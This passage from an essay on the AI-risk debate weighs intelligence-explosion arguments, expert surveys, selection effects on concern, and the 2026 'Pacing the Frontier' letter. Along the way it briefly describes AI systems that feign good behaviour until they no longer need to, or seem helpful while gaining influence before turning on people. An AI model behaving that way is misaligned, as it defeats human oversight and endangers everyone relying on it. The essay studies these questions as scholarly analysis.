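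Each side can claim some support from later events. Language models learned their abilities from an enormous amount of human writing, and several companies have built similar models, as Hanson would expect. But if Chan and colleagues are right that one company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers on its own software, that company would not need to share what those researchers discovered.

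A rapid takeoff could also happen without a lone winner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several organisations that learn from one another's improvements, and finds that their combined research can become self-amplifying even when no single organisation's research is.

Hanson clearly knows the case for danger, having spent years arguing with Yudkowsky, who helped make it. If Hanson is right, a single machine is unlikely to seize the world overnight, which is the scenario Yudkowsky emphasises most. This is a strong objection to one version of the takeoff premise, but it only partly answers the case for danger, because many badly aligned systems spread across the economy could also leave humans without control.

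### Do diminishing returns prevent an explosion?

The philosopher David Thorstad is the most thorough critic of the intelligence explosion itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that "general intelligence" is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level. He objects only to the claim that self-improving systems will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

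He first shows how strong that claim is. Something that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, so ordinary exponential growth is often far too slow to support it. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and growth reaches infinity on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

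Growth can look hyperbolic for a while and then level off. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model had it reaching infinity in 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad then gives five reasons for doubt:

1. An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced less than one.
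3. A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but not the rest, it can become only ten times faster.
4. Hardware is running into physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
5. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

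Thorstad's second reason, diminishing returns, is his best known but probably not his strongest. Diminishing returns prevent an intelligence explosion only if they outweigh the growth of the AI research workforce. Chan and colleagues model this balance.

Thorstad's own example of computer chips suggests that the workforce could grow fast enough. Between 1971 and 2014, he reports, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. That makes about 21 doublings, so each took roughly 14% more research effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, each would have taken only about 57% as long as the one before. Chip research never worked like this, since better chips don't add researchers. But the example shows that ideas can get harder to find for decades at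 a rate that a self-improving workforce would easily outpace.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives an exact condition of this kind, which shows how much depends on bottlenecks. Better AI can increase research capacity by making each computer do more, or by taking over tasks that only humans could do. In the model, the slower of these two improvements eventually limits how fast research capacity grows. An explosion happens if that growth is still fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

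The most serious bottleneck may be computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) analyses it using σ, a measure of how easily extra research labour can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, researchers can make do with fewer experiments, and an explosion needs only the condition on diminishing returns that Chan and colleagues use. If σ is below 1, experiments limit what any number of AI researchers can achieve. An explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that human researchers alone could have set it off. Nobody has observed that, so Thorstad is probably right if σ is below 1.

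Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe attempts to estimate σ as inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra computing power, or more cheaply by asking managers how much each would help.

Thorstad's fifth reason depends on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, each gain of a fixed number of points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about the same factor, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The scale doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the strength of the feedback loop is the same however one measures capability.

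Thorstad has read the advocates closely, and some of his criticisms of them are hard to answer. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that more intelligent designers always produce proportionately more intelligent machines. He supports this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was only fairly slightly more able, yet he could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, before the easy discoveries had been made, and that it can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. He similarly objects that a computer copy of a human brain might well improve quickly at first, but Bostrom gives little reason to think it would go on doing so, and Bostrom himself concedes that returns might soon diminish.

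So Thorstad knows the argument and disputes an inference in it. The main limitation of his objection is that it concerns a very high level of machine intelligence. He takes that level from real advocates, such as Chalmers, who imagines a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. But people could lose control to a much less capable machine. If AI research ran ten times faster for a year or two and then slowed down, as population growth did, Thorstad would be right about the singularity, but the world might still be in serious danger.

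### Has a takeoff begun?

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI is already speeding up its own improvement enough for progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or training compute. Their answer depends on the product of three numbers: how much progress comes from research effort, how much AI capability adds to research effort, and how much capability comes from better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

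They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI, and put the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if one more point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the gap between Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

The actual figure seems to be lower than 15%. The index has risen by 16 points since Anthropic released its first coding agent in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of roughly 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overstated the benefit. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun.

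This is the best available evidence against the claim that takeoff is already under way, but it is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of each point has been growing. If the effect rose steadily from zero, an average of 9% would mean about 17% for the latest point, which is above the 15% threshold. If the engineers' true gain was only twofold, the latest point would be worth about 9%. Nobody outside the companies has the data to choose between these figures. Cunningham and colleagues also assumed that research effort tripled each year, and if it has grown faster than that, the threshold is higher than 15%.

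*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is also cautious. It cites a study of software research that found returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but calls the evidence inconclusive. So researchers who take the danger seriously agree with Thorstad that the growth assumptions need better support. They disagree with him about how likely the assumptions are to be true and whether to prepare before the evidence arrives.

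Some critics draw a stronger conclusion than their evidence allows. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) claims to refute Good and Bostrom on the grounds that companies are paying more for smaller gains. Annual spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. However, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* warns that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress speed up, and that fast progress can occur without self-amplification.

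This time the objection is to the right premise, but the evidence has little bearing on it. Gains in MMLU scores must shrink as models approach 100%. More importantly, Good's argument is about what happens when machines do the research, and humans did nearly all of it in those years. Someone who believes in the intelligence explosion would also expect human researchers to need more resources for each improvement than for the last.

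### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the most widely discussed sceptical essay of recent years, "AI as Normal Technology", in April 2025. They use "normal" to cover even technologies as important as electricity, to which they compare AI. Electricity changed almost everything, but this took decades because factories had to reorganise their work before they gained much from it.

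Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between better AI methods, useful products and the adoption of those products. They argue that companies can improve the methods quickly, but that people, organisations and laws change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A sudden advance in AI methods therefore needn't change society suddenly.

They also think the literature focuses too much on intelligence and too little on power. What a system can do depends on what people allow it to control, and people can limit its access, audit its behaviour and test it on small tasks first. A machine that took its instructions as literally as the one in the paperclip story would fail at ordinary errands long before anybody put it in charge of a factory.

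Defenders answer this last point with Bostrom's argument that a dangerous system may understand exactly what people want and behave well until it no longer needs to. Narayanan and Kapoor know this argument, and they regard deception by AI as a serious engineering problem to be solved during development, like others. The July 2026 incident poses some difficulty for their view, since limited access was the safeguard that failed. They could fairly respond that the incident shows why companies need better safeguards of the kind they recommend.

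The main reply to their point about slow adoption comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published the same month. In it, a company first uses its AI to speed up its own research, which doesn't require hospitals and banks to change how they work. Superintelligence could therefore arrive while most of the economy has hardly adopted AI.

Cunningham and colleagues collected figures that support both sides. In a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. That is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But inside OpenAI, the share of research computing power that went to coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. Adoption can evidently be very slow in the wider economy even when it is very fast inside an AI company, and the takeoff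 premise depends mainly on adoption inside the company.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both groups agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem and that people shouldn't hand critical systems to AI. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed, as early as 2027, a system that could do almost everything humans do, it would not be a normal technology. They therefore disagree mainly about whether such a system is near and how abruptly it would appear. Each group understood the other's position well enough to write down where they differ.

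### Where the premises diverge

Critics who write long essays may be unusual. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) examined a larger group, the guests of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose long interviews often deal with AI. They used language models to break down what guests said between April 2018 and March 2026 into conclusions and their premises. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. They compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one by a different speaker and looked for the propositions on which the two conflicted.

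They counted a conflict as a "root" if settling the others would not resolve it. The table compares the content of the arguments with what the speakers disagreed about.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

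Disagreements about definitions make up the small remainder. Speakers disagreed mostly about how AI works and what it will do, and much less about the present state of the world or what would be good. Koçak and colleagues sum up the difference as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as an artefact whose makers can anticipate and control what it does, while pessimists see it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what people can foresee.

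LeCun and Yampolskiy both know the arguments, but their estimates of the danger lie at opposite extremes. In an interview, LeCun argued that AI will advance gradually, that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that personal AI assistants will block manipulation by other AIs much as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual-motion machine. He argued that the most complex software ever written would have to stay free of faults for a century or more, with no second chance after an extinction. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

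The fourth prediction was that most sceptics would attack something like the film version of the danger. Koçak and colleagues found an argument close to the one about horns, that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and it didn't evolve. It appeared in 6 of the optimistic arguments. Ten relied on the claim that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which contradicts a premise that the case for urgent concern needs. The main text of their study gives counts for only these two of the 38 optimistic mechanisms, so the counts don't show what share of all the objections are misdirected, but they don't suggest that most are.

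The two sides were also mostly discussing the same question. In 82% of the pairs on existential risk, the two conclusions were incompatible, compared with only 26% of the pairs on whether AI companions harm human relationships.

The method probably makes the speakers look better informed than they were. About three-quarters of the conclusions in the study rested on at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated, which the language models supplied on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. The models might give a guest who had confused instrumental convergence with a survival instinct a more coherent argument than the one he had in mind. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 reconstructed arguments they checked, but they were judging whether the reconstructions matched what the speakers said, not whether the speakers knew the literature. Podcast guests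 are also more practised at arguing about AI than most researchers.

### Worried experts disagree too

People who work on AI safety know these arguments as well as anyone, yet their estimates of the risk vary widely. In 2021 Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance, and Scott Alexander summarises the results in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from AI was about 10%, but individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

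The researchers didn't agree on what would go wrong either. Carlier and his co-authors described five scenarios:

- a sudden takeoff to superintelligence;
- AI systems that seem helpful while they gain influence, and turn on people when something disturbs the balance;
- a society that slowly decays because its AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people value;
- a war between countries that AI somehow provokes;
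- deliberate misuse, for instance by terrorists or dictators.

All five scenarios received roughly the same probability, and "something else" received more than any of them. Only the first scenario requires a rapid takeoff, and the last two don't require an AI with goals of its own. So a specialist in AI safety could share much of Thorstad's doubt about an intelligence explosion and remain as worried as before.

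Estimates in a more recent survey were higher but varied just as widely. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field answered a questionnaire before a private summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people put the chance at 70% or more.

Whether this group agrees more closely than AI researchers in general depends on the measure. The middle half of the leaders' answers ran from 14% to 50%, a gap of 36 percentage points, compared with about 1% to 25%, a gap of 24 points, in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. But the leaders agree more closely when the answers are converted to odds. The odds at the top of their range were about six times those at the bottom, compared with about 33 times for the researchers. The leaders agree that the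 danger is far from negligible, as the third prediction requires, but people who thought it negligible were very unlikely to become leaders in the field or receive an invitation.

Some of the remaining disagreement was about when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the economy. People gave this a 50% chance of happening by dates ranging from 2027 to 2045, and those who expected it sooner tended to put the risk higher, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a disaster. One person would not call humanity disempowered if human preferences still shaped the future after humans as they exist today were gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

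They also disagreed about which danger deserved more effort. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on the risk that people will use AI to seize power. Opinion leaned slightly towards doing less work on the risk that a misaligned AI will seize power, which is the danger that instrumental convergence describes.

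## How selection and incentives link familiarity with concern

People who think the danger is negligible rarely become leaders in AI safety. Similarly, when researchers choose what to read, those who are unworried can skip the arguments about the danger. People who know the arguments may then be more worried than people who don't, even if the arguments have never persuaded anyone.

### A link without persuasion

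In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, 100 are already worried about superintelligence. Of these, 60% read the literature on existential risk, compared with 10% of the other 900, and nobody changes their mind.

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the literature | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Did not read it | 40 | 810 | about 5% |

Readers are about eight times as likely to be worried as non-readers. The correlation between reading and worrying is 0.42, nearly twice the one Field found in his 2025 survey.

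Persuasion could produce the same table. Suppose that only 47 of the 1,000 are worried at first and that a random 150 read the literature. About seven of these readers are already worried, and reading persuades 53 of the other 143. There are then 60 worried readers and 40 worried non-readers, as before, so a survey taken afterwards would not show which of the two histories had occurred.

Selection can even make reading appear to increase concern when it actually reduces it. In the first history, suppose that reading reassured 20 of the 60 worried readers and alarmed nobody. Then 40 of the 150 readers (27%) would still be worried, compared with about 5% of non-readers.

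Selection and persuasion overlap, because few people fear superintelligence before they have heard any reason to. Suppose two researchers hear a two-minute version of the argument from a colleague. One finds it plausible and reads a book about it, while the other finds it silly and doesn't. The second researcher ends up both sceptical and ignorant, but he is ignorant because he was sceptical. He might still change his mind if he read the book, but we can't infer that from the fact that he hasn't.

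### Why most philosophers of religion are theists

Philosophy of religion is a well-studied case of the same problem. In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) compares three surveys, in which 60% to 73% of philosophers of religion were theists, as were 12% to 24% of other philosophers.

In a 2009 post on What's Wrong with the World, a blogger proposed that results of this kind arise because philosophers of religion have studied the arguments for God's existence in depth and understand them best. On this view, if they find those arguments convincing, most other academic philosophers are more confident in atheism than they should be. The unfamiliarity explanation of doubt about AI has the same form, but many people who accept one explanation would probably reject the other.

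De Cruz surveyed 139 philosophers of religion and asked why they had chosen the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. About 44% gave a religious upbringing or identity as a reason. Seventeen had gone from religious belief to non-belief or agnosticism, often as undergraduates, and 13 had gone the other way. Studying philosophy had evidently not turned a group of unbelievers into theists. The blog Skeptic Ink reports an analysis of De Cruz's data on these changes that also favours selection as the explanation, because the ratio of theists to atheists and agnostics was even higher before respondents encountered the philosophy of religion.

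The survey relies on people's recollections, sometimes of decades earlier, and it misses anyone who changed their mind and left the field. The evidence for selection is still good, because the imbalance was there at the start.

Counting converts can mislead, however, when one group starts out much larger. De Cruz reports that about a third of the atheists and agnostics in her survey were former believers, while only 13% of the theists were former atheists or agnostics. These figures don't show that the arguments favour atheism, because far more people started as theists and could convert. If we work backwards from her figures and leave out people with less conventional beliefs, about 14% of the original theists stopped believing, and about 34% of the original atheists and agnostics became theists. The second group had only about 32 people, and some of them may have taken up the subject because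 they had converted.

Counts of converts can mislead in the same way with AI. If 900 researchers are unworried and 100 are worried, and 5% of each group change sides, 45 will become worried and five will stop worrying, a ratio of nine to one even though neither side is more persuasive. We therefore can't learn much from a list of eminent scientists who have come to fear AI unless we know how many started out unworried.

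Selection may not be the whole explanation, even in the philosophy of religion. First Things' *Arguments for Believers* (2012) quotes an earlier analysis by De Cruz of how philosophers rate arguments against God's existence. Their own religious belief was the main predictor of their ratings, but specialising in the philosophy of religion also made a difference after she allowed for belief. Specialists may have understood the arguments better or absorbed their colleagues' opinions. De Cruz warns that people who mostly meet others like themselves can misjudge how many other philosophers share their views.

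She also argues that a Christian who learns that his upbringing led him to the subject has not learned that his conclusions are unreliable. That seems right, and it applies to worried AI researchers too. Someone who read Bostrom because she was already anxious may still have judged his arguments well. Selection is a reason to distrust a count of how many informed people are worried, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

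### How to tell selection from persuasion

The easiest improvement would be to ask people what they think before they read any of the literature. Of the 150 readers, 60 would already be worried in the scenario where nobody changes their mind, compared with only about seven in the scenario where the literature persuades people.

Early answers are not enough, because people who choose to read about AI risk may also follow AI news more closely, and the news, rather than the reading, may change their minds. Researchers could be randomly assigned to two equal groups, with one group paid to read a book about AI risk. Suppose the payment raises the share who read it from 15% to 60%. If the literature persuades people at the rate in the second history, about 26% of those offered the money will end up worried, compared with 10% of the rest. If it persuades nobody, the figure will be 10% in both groups.

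The comparison has to include everyone offered the money, even those who never opened the book. If the researchers counted only the people who finished it, they would reintroduce selection bias, because people who found the first chapter absurd would be most likely to stop reading.

Finally, researchers have to ask readers for their views again months later. A reader may be alarmed for a week, or may agree out of politeness to whoever sent the book, and both effects should fade. Researchers also have to pursue people who stop answering, because they may be the ones who were least impressed.

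None of the exposure studies so far has combined a record of prior views, a comparison group, and a follow-up. Field did not follow up with his readers, Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and Gates had no record of what researchers thought before the interviews.

### Laboratories and universities

Researchers choose where to work as well as what to read, and where they work seems to be related to what they expect from AI. For their 2025 interviews about automating AI research, Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Of those 25, eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

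Twenty of the 25 participants considered such automation one of the most severe and urgent risks, but this is weak evidence about researchers in general. Field and colleagues found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations. Researchers who thought the subject foolish were unlikely to come up in such a search or to spend an hour talking about it.

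Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path from today's coding tools to automated research, but the academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One PhD student thought current language models could not produce ideas that change how a field works, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those will be. Several academics accepted that explosive growth was possible but were not much concerned about it.

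The division wasn't perfect, since one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student and one company researcher expected gradual change that people could observe. Only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. The comparison is also partly between career stages, because five of the nine academics were PhD students and all the company participants were research scientists. Field and colleagues used Anthropic's model Claude to sort people's positions into categories, and with so few people, a few errors would change the results.

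### Four explanations for the divide

Some participants thought academics don't talk about the subject. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers "even think about this problem". Another said that anyone who raised it at a university risked seeming "a bit of a crackpot", although people discuss such ideas freely in Silicon Valley. A company researcher reported that leaders there encourage staff to discuss it, even staff who don't believe in human-level AI, whereas academics worry about losing funding.

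If these accounts are accurate, many academics are unfamiliar with the argument for an intelligence explosion because the subject is embarrassing. That supports the unfamiliarity explanation, but it doesn't show whether they would accept the argument once they could discuss it safely. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, in which people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Researchers trained to find fault will doubt sound arguments as well as unsound ones.

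Participants also mentioned that people who already believe in rapid progress often leave universities for the companies. Their departure would make those who remain at universities more sceptical on average, which would widen the gap in views between the two groups even if nobody changed their mind.

Sceptical participants said that companies have a financial incentive to make large promises because they depend on investors, whereas academics depend on reviewers, who punish such promises. A startup founder remarked that the laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and must therefore manage investors' expectations.

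Company researchers said they see progress first. One recalled what systems could do two and four years ago, and the arguments people made then about what AI would never do, which "just turned out to be false". That experience provides evidence that most academics lack. But companies have usually released their models within months, so academics could try them too. Such a short head start can explain why opinion in universities lags, but not why a disagreement lasts for years.

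The head start may grow. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected them to release such models publicly. If companies do keep them internal, academics' doubts would rest on older systems than the ones in question, and outsiders would find it harder to check what company staff claimed to have seen.

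The explanations make different predictions about people who change jobs. If believers join the laboratories, new recruits should already expect faster progress than the colleagues they leave behind. If seeing progress changes their views, the change should come during their first year. If salaries and shares are responsible, their views should change back after they leave and sell the shares. Field and colleagues found mixed views among people who had left the leading companies, but their sample included only four.

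People's reports about other groups also need checking. Participants who knew the Chinese research community said that most people there doubt an intelligence explosion, and some described similar doubts in Europe. Yet in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform humans earlier than others did and gave higher estimates of the risk. The questions differed, and Asia includes more than China, but the conflict is a reason for caution about company researchers' accounts of what academics think.

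### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

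The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they turned to the government because a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. The companies therefore want rules that apply to all of them and a neutral way to verify compliance.

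The timing suggests that events influenced the signatories more than reading did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that only a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and an intrusion into at least one other company, Modal Labs. David Krueger, one of the researchers behind the 2025 interviews, guessed in Nolan's article that many people signed out of "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes.

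Seventy signatories added public comments, and some fit the claim that insiders see progress first. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of testing what AI can do. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that a year earlier he had written his own code with suggestions from Claude, but that he now gave Claude instructions and wrote no code himself.

Other comments come from people who clearly know the literature. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, a comparison Yudkowsky developed. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters". This resembles Bostrom's warning about systems that behave well only while someone is testing them.

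But some people signed without expecting a catastrophe. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes the most likely, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Some people wrote mainly about competition with China, jobs or who will control AI, which are worries that don't depend on a machine having goals of its own.

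The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the first day and counted them by employer:

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so the proportion of staff who signed must have been much higher at Anthropic. Selection would explain this, because Anthropic's founders set out to focus on AI safety and have attracted employees who care about it. But Amodei's signature may also have encouraged his staff to add theirs. The list isn't enough to separate these causes, and nobody counted the employees who read the letter and declined to sign. The list also includes recruiters and salespeople, so it isn't a poll of researchers.

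The letter shows that some people with experience of building AI, not only outsiders, worry about losing control of it. It can't show that company researchers worry more than academics, because only company employees could sign. Many people outside the companies have asked for something stronger. AI Safety Newsletter reports that more than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, have called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

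### Who gains from which opinion

People who doubt the danger often say that the companies' warnings are a form of marketing. VentureBeat's *Open letter calling for AI pause shines light on fierce debate* reports that critics of an earlier letter, from 2023, complained that talk of distant dangers fed the hype about AI and distracted from present harms such as bias and misinformation. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, critics of "Pacing the Frontier" accused its signatories of showing off their virtue, being naive about China and asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. They also suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

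Marketing could explain belief in some of the premises better than belief in others. A company that needs investors has a reason to tell them that its systems will soon match human researchers and improve quickly, so we should discount what its staff say about takeoff. It has no similar reason to say that it may lose control of those systems, because saying so would alarm customers and invite regulation. The most profitable message would be that superintelligence is near and that the company can manage it. An employee who agrees that superintelligence is near but denies that the company can manage it is not simply repeating that message.

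Regulatory capture better explains why executives might stress the danger, since small rivals may be unable to afford to comply with strict rules. Ordinary employees could benefit too if they own shares. Joseph Krisciunas, a signatory from OpenAI, called his endorsement conflicted because he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture". The wish to look virtuous is a poor explanation for the 267 people who signed anonymously, since they got no public credit.

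Employees also have reasons to keep quiet about danger. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that in 2024 current and former staff of the two companies said broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. Someone who relied only on public statements from company staff might then have underestimated how worried they were. By July 2026 speaking out was presumably less risky, at least for people whose chief executive or chief scientist had signed the same letter.

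Academics also have mixed incentives, since fear of ridicule pushes them towards scepticism about an intelligence explosion, while industry money may push them the other way. Shah (2025), in *The steep cost of capture*, summarises an argument by Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, that funding from large technology companies has biased research on the social costs and benefits of language models. She thinks the money makes researchers complacent about overblown claims. If she is right, academics who depend on it should be too willing to believe what companies say about their systems. The academics Field and colleagues interviewed leaned towards doubt, so industry money probably isn't the main reason for their views.

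Safety researchers would lose the most if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Their salaries, grants and reputations depend on other people taking it seriously, and a researcher who has spent ten years on the alignment problem would find it painful to conclude that it was never a problem. These incentives are a good reason not to treat their agreement as independent confirmation. They explain less well why researchers entered the field, since most could earn at least as much making AI systems more capable. Nor do they explain where the arguments came from, because I. J. Good wrote about the intelligence explosion long before anyone could make a career of worrying about it. Funders also have little reason to support work on a problem that nobody can solve, so the most useful belief for a safety researcher's career is that the danger is serious but manageable.

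The same interests affect the studies of expert opinion. A fellowship supported Field's survey, Open Philanthropy paid for the eight-week collaboration between sceptics and worried participants, and a programme that trains people in AI safety funded the 2025 interviews. Sceptics have paid for few such studies. The results didn't always suit the funders, since the sceptics in the collaboration hardly changed their views. But sceptical funders might have asked different questions, such as how well safety researchers know the objections.

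Almost any opinion about AI is convenient for somebody, so an accusation of bias is easy to make and hard to refute. In the likelihood model, an incentive matters because it makes an expert more likely to say the same thing whether or not the case is sound. That brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1, which makes the expert's opinion weaker evidence. A listener should therefore give less weight to a safety researcher who calls the danger serious or a head of a product team who dismisses it, but should not treat either opinion as evidence for the opposite view.

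Opinions deserve more weight when people have something to lose by holding them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been a leading advocate of faster AI development. Axios reports that he said the July break-in had forced the company to pause its own training, and that the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development". A pause sets back a company in a race, so it is better evidence of real concern than a signature on a letter. Similarly, a safety researcher who publicly concluded that the danger was small would be risking a career, so that conclusion would deserve more weight than the same one from someone who had never taken the danger seriously.
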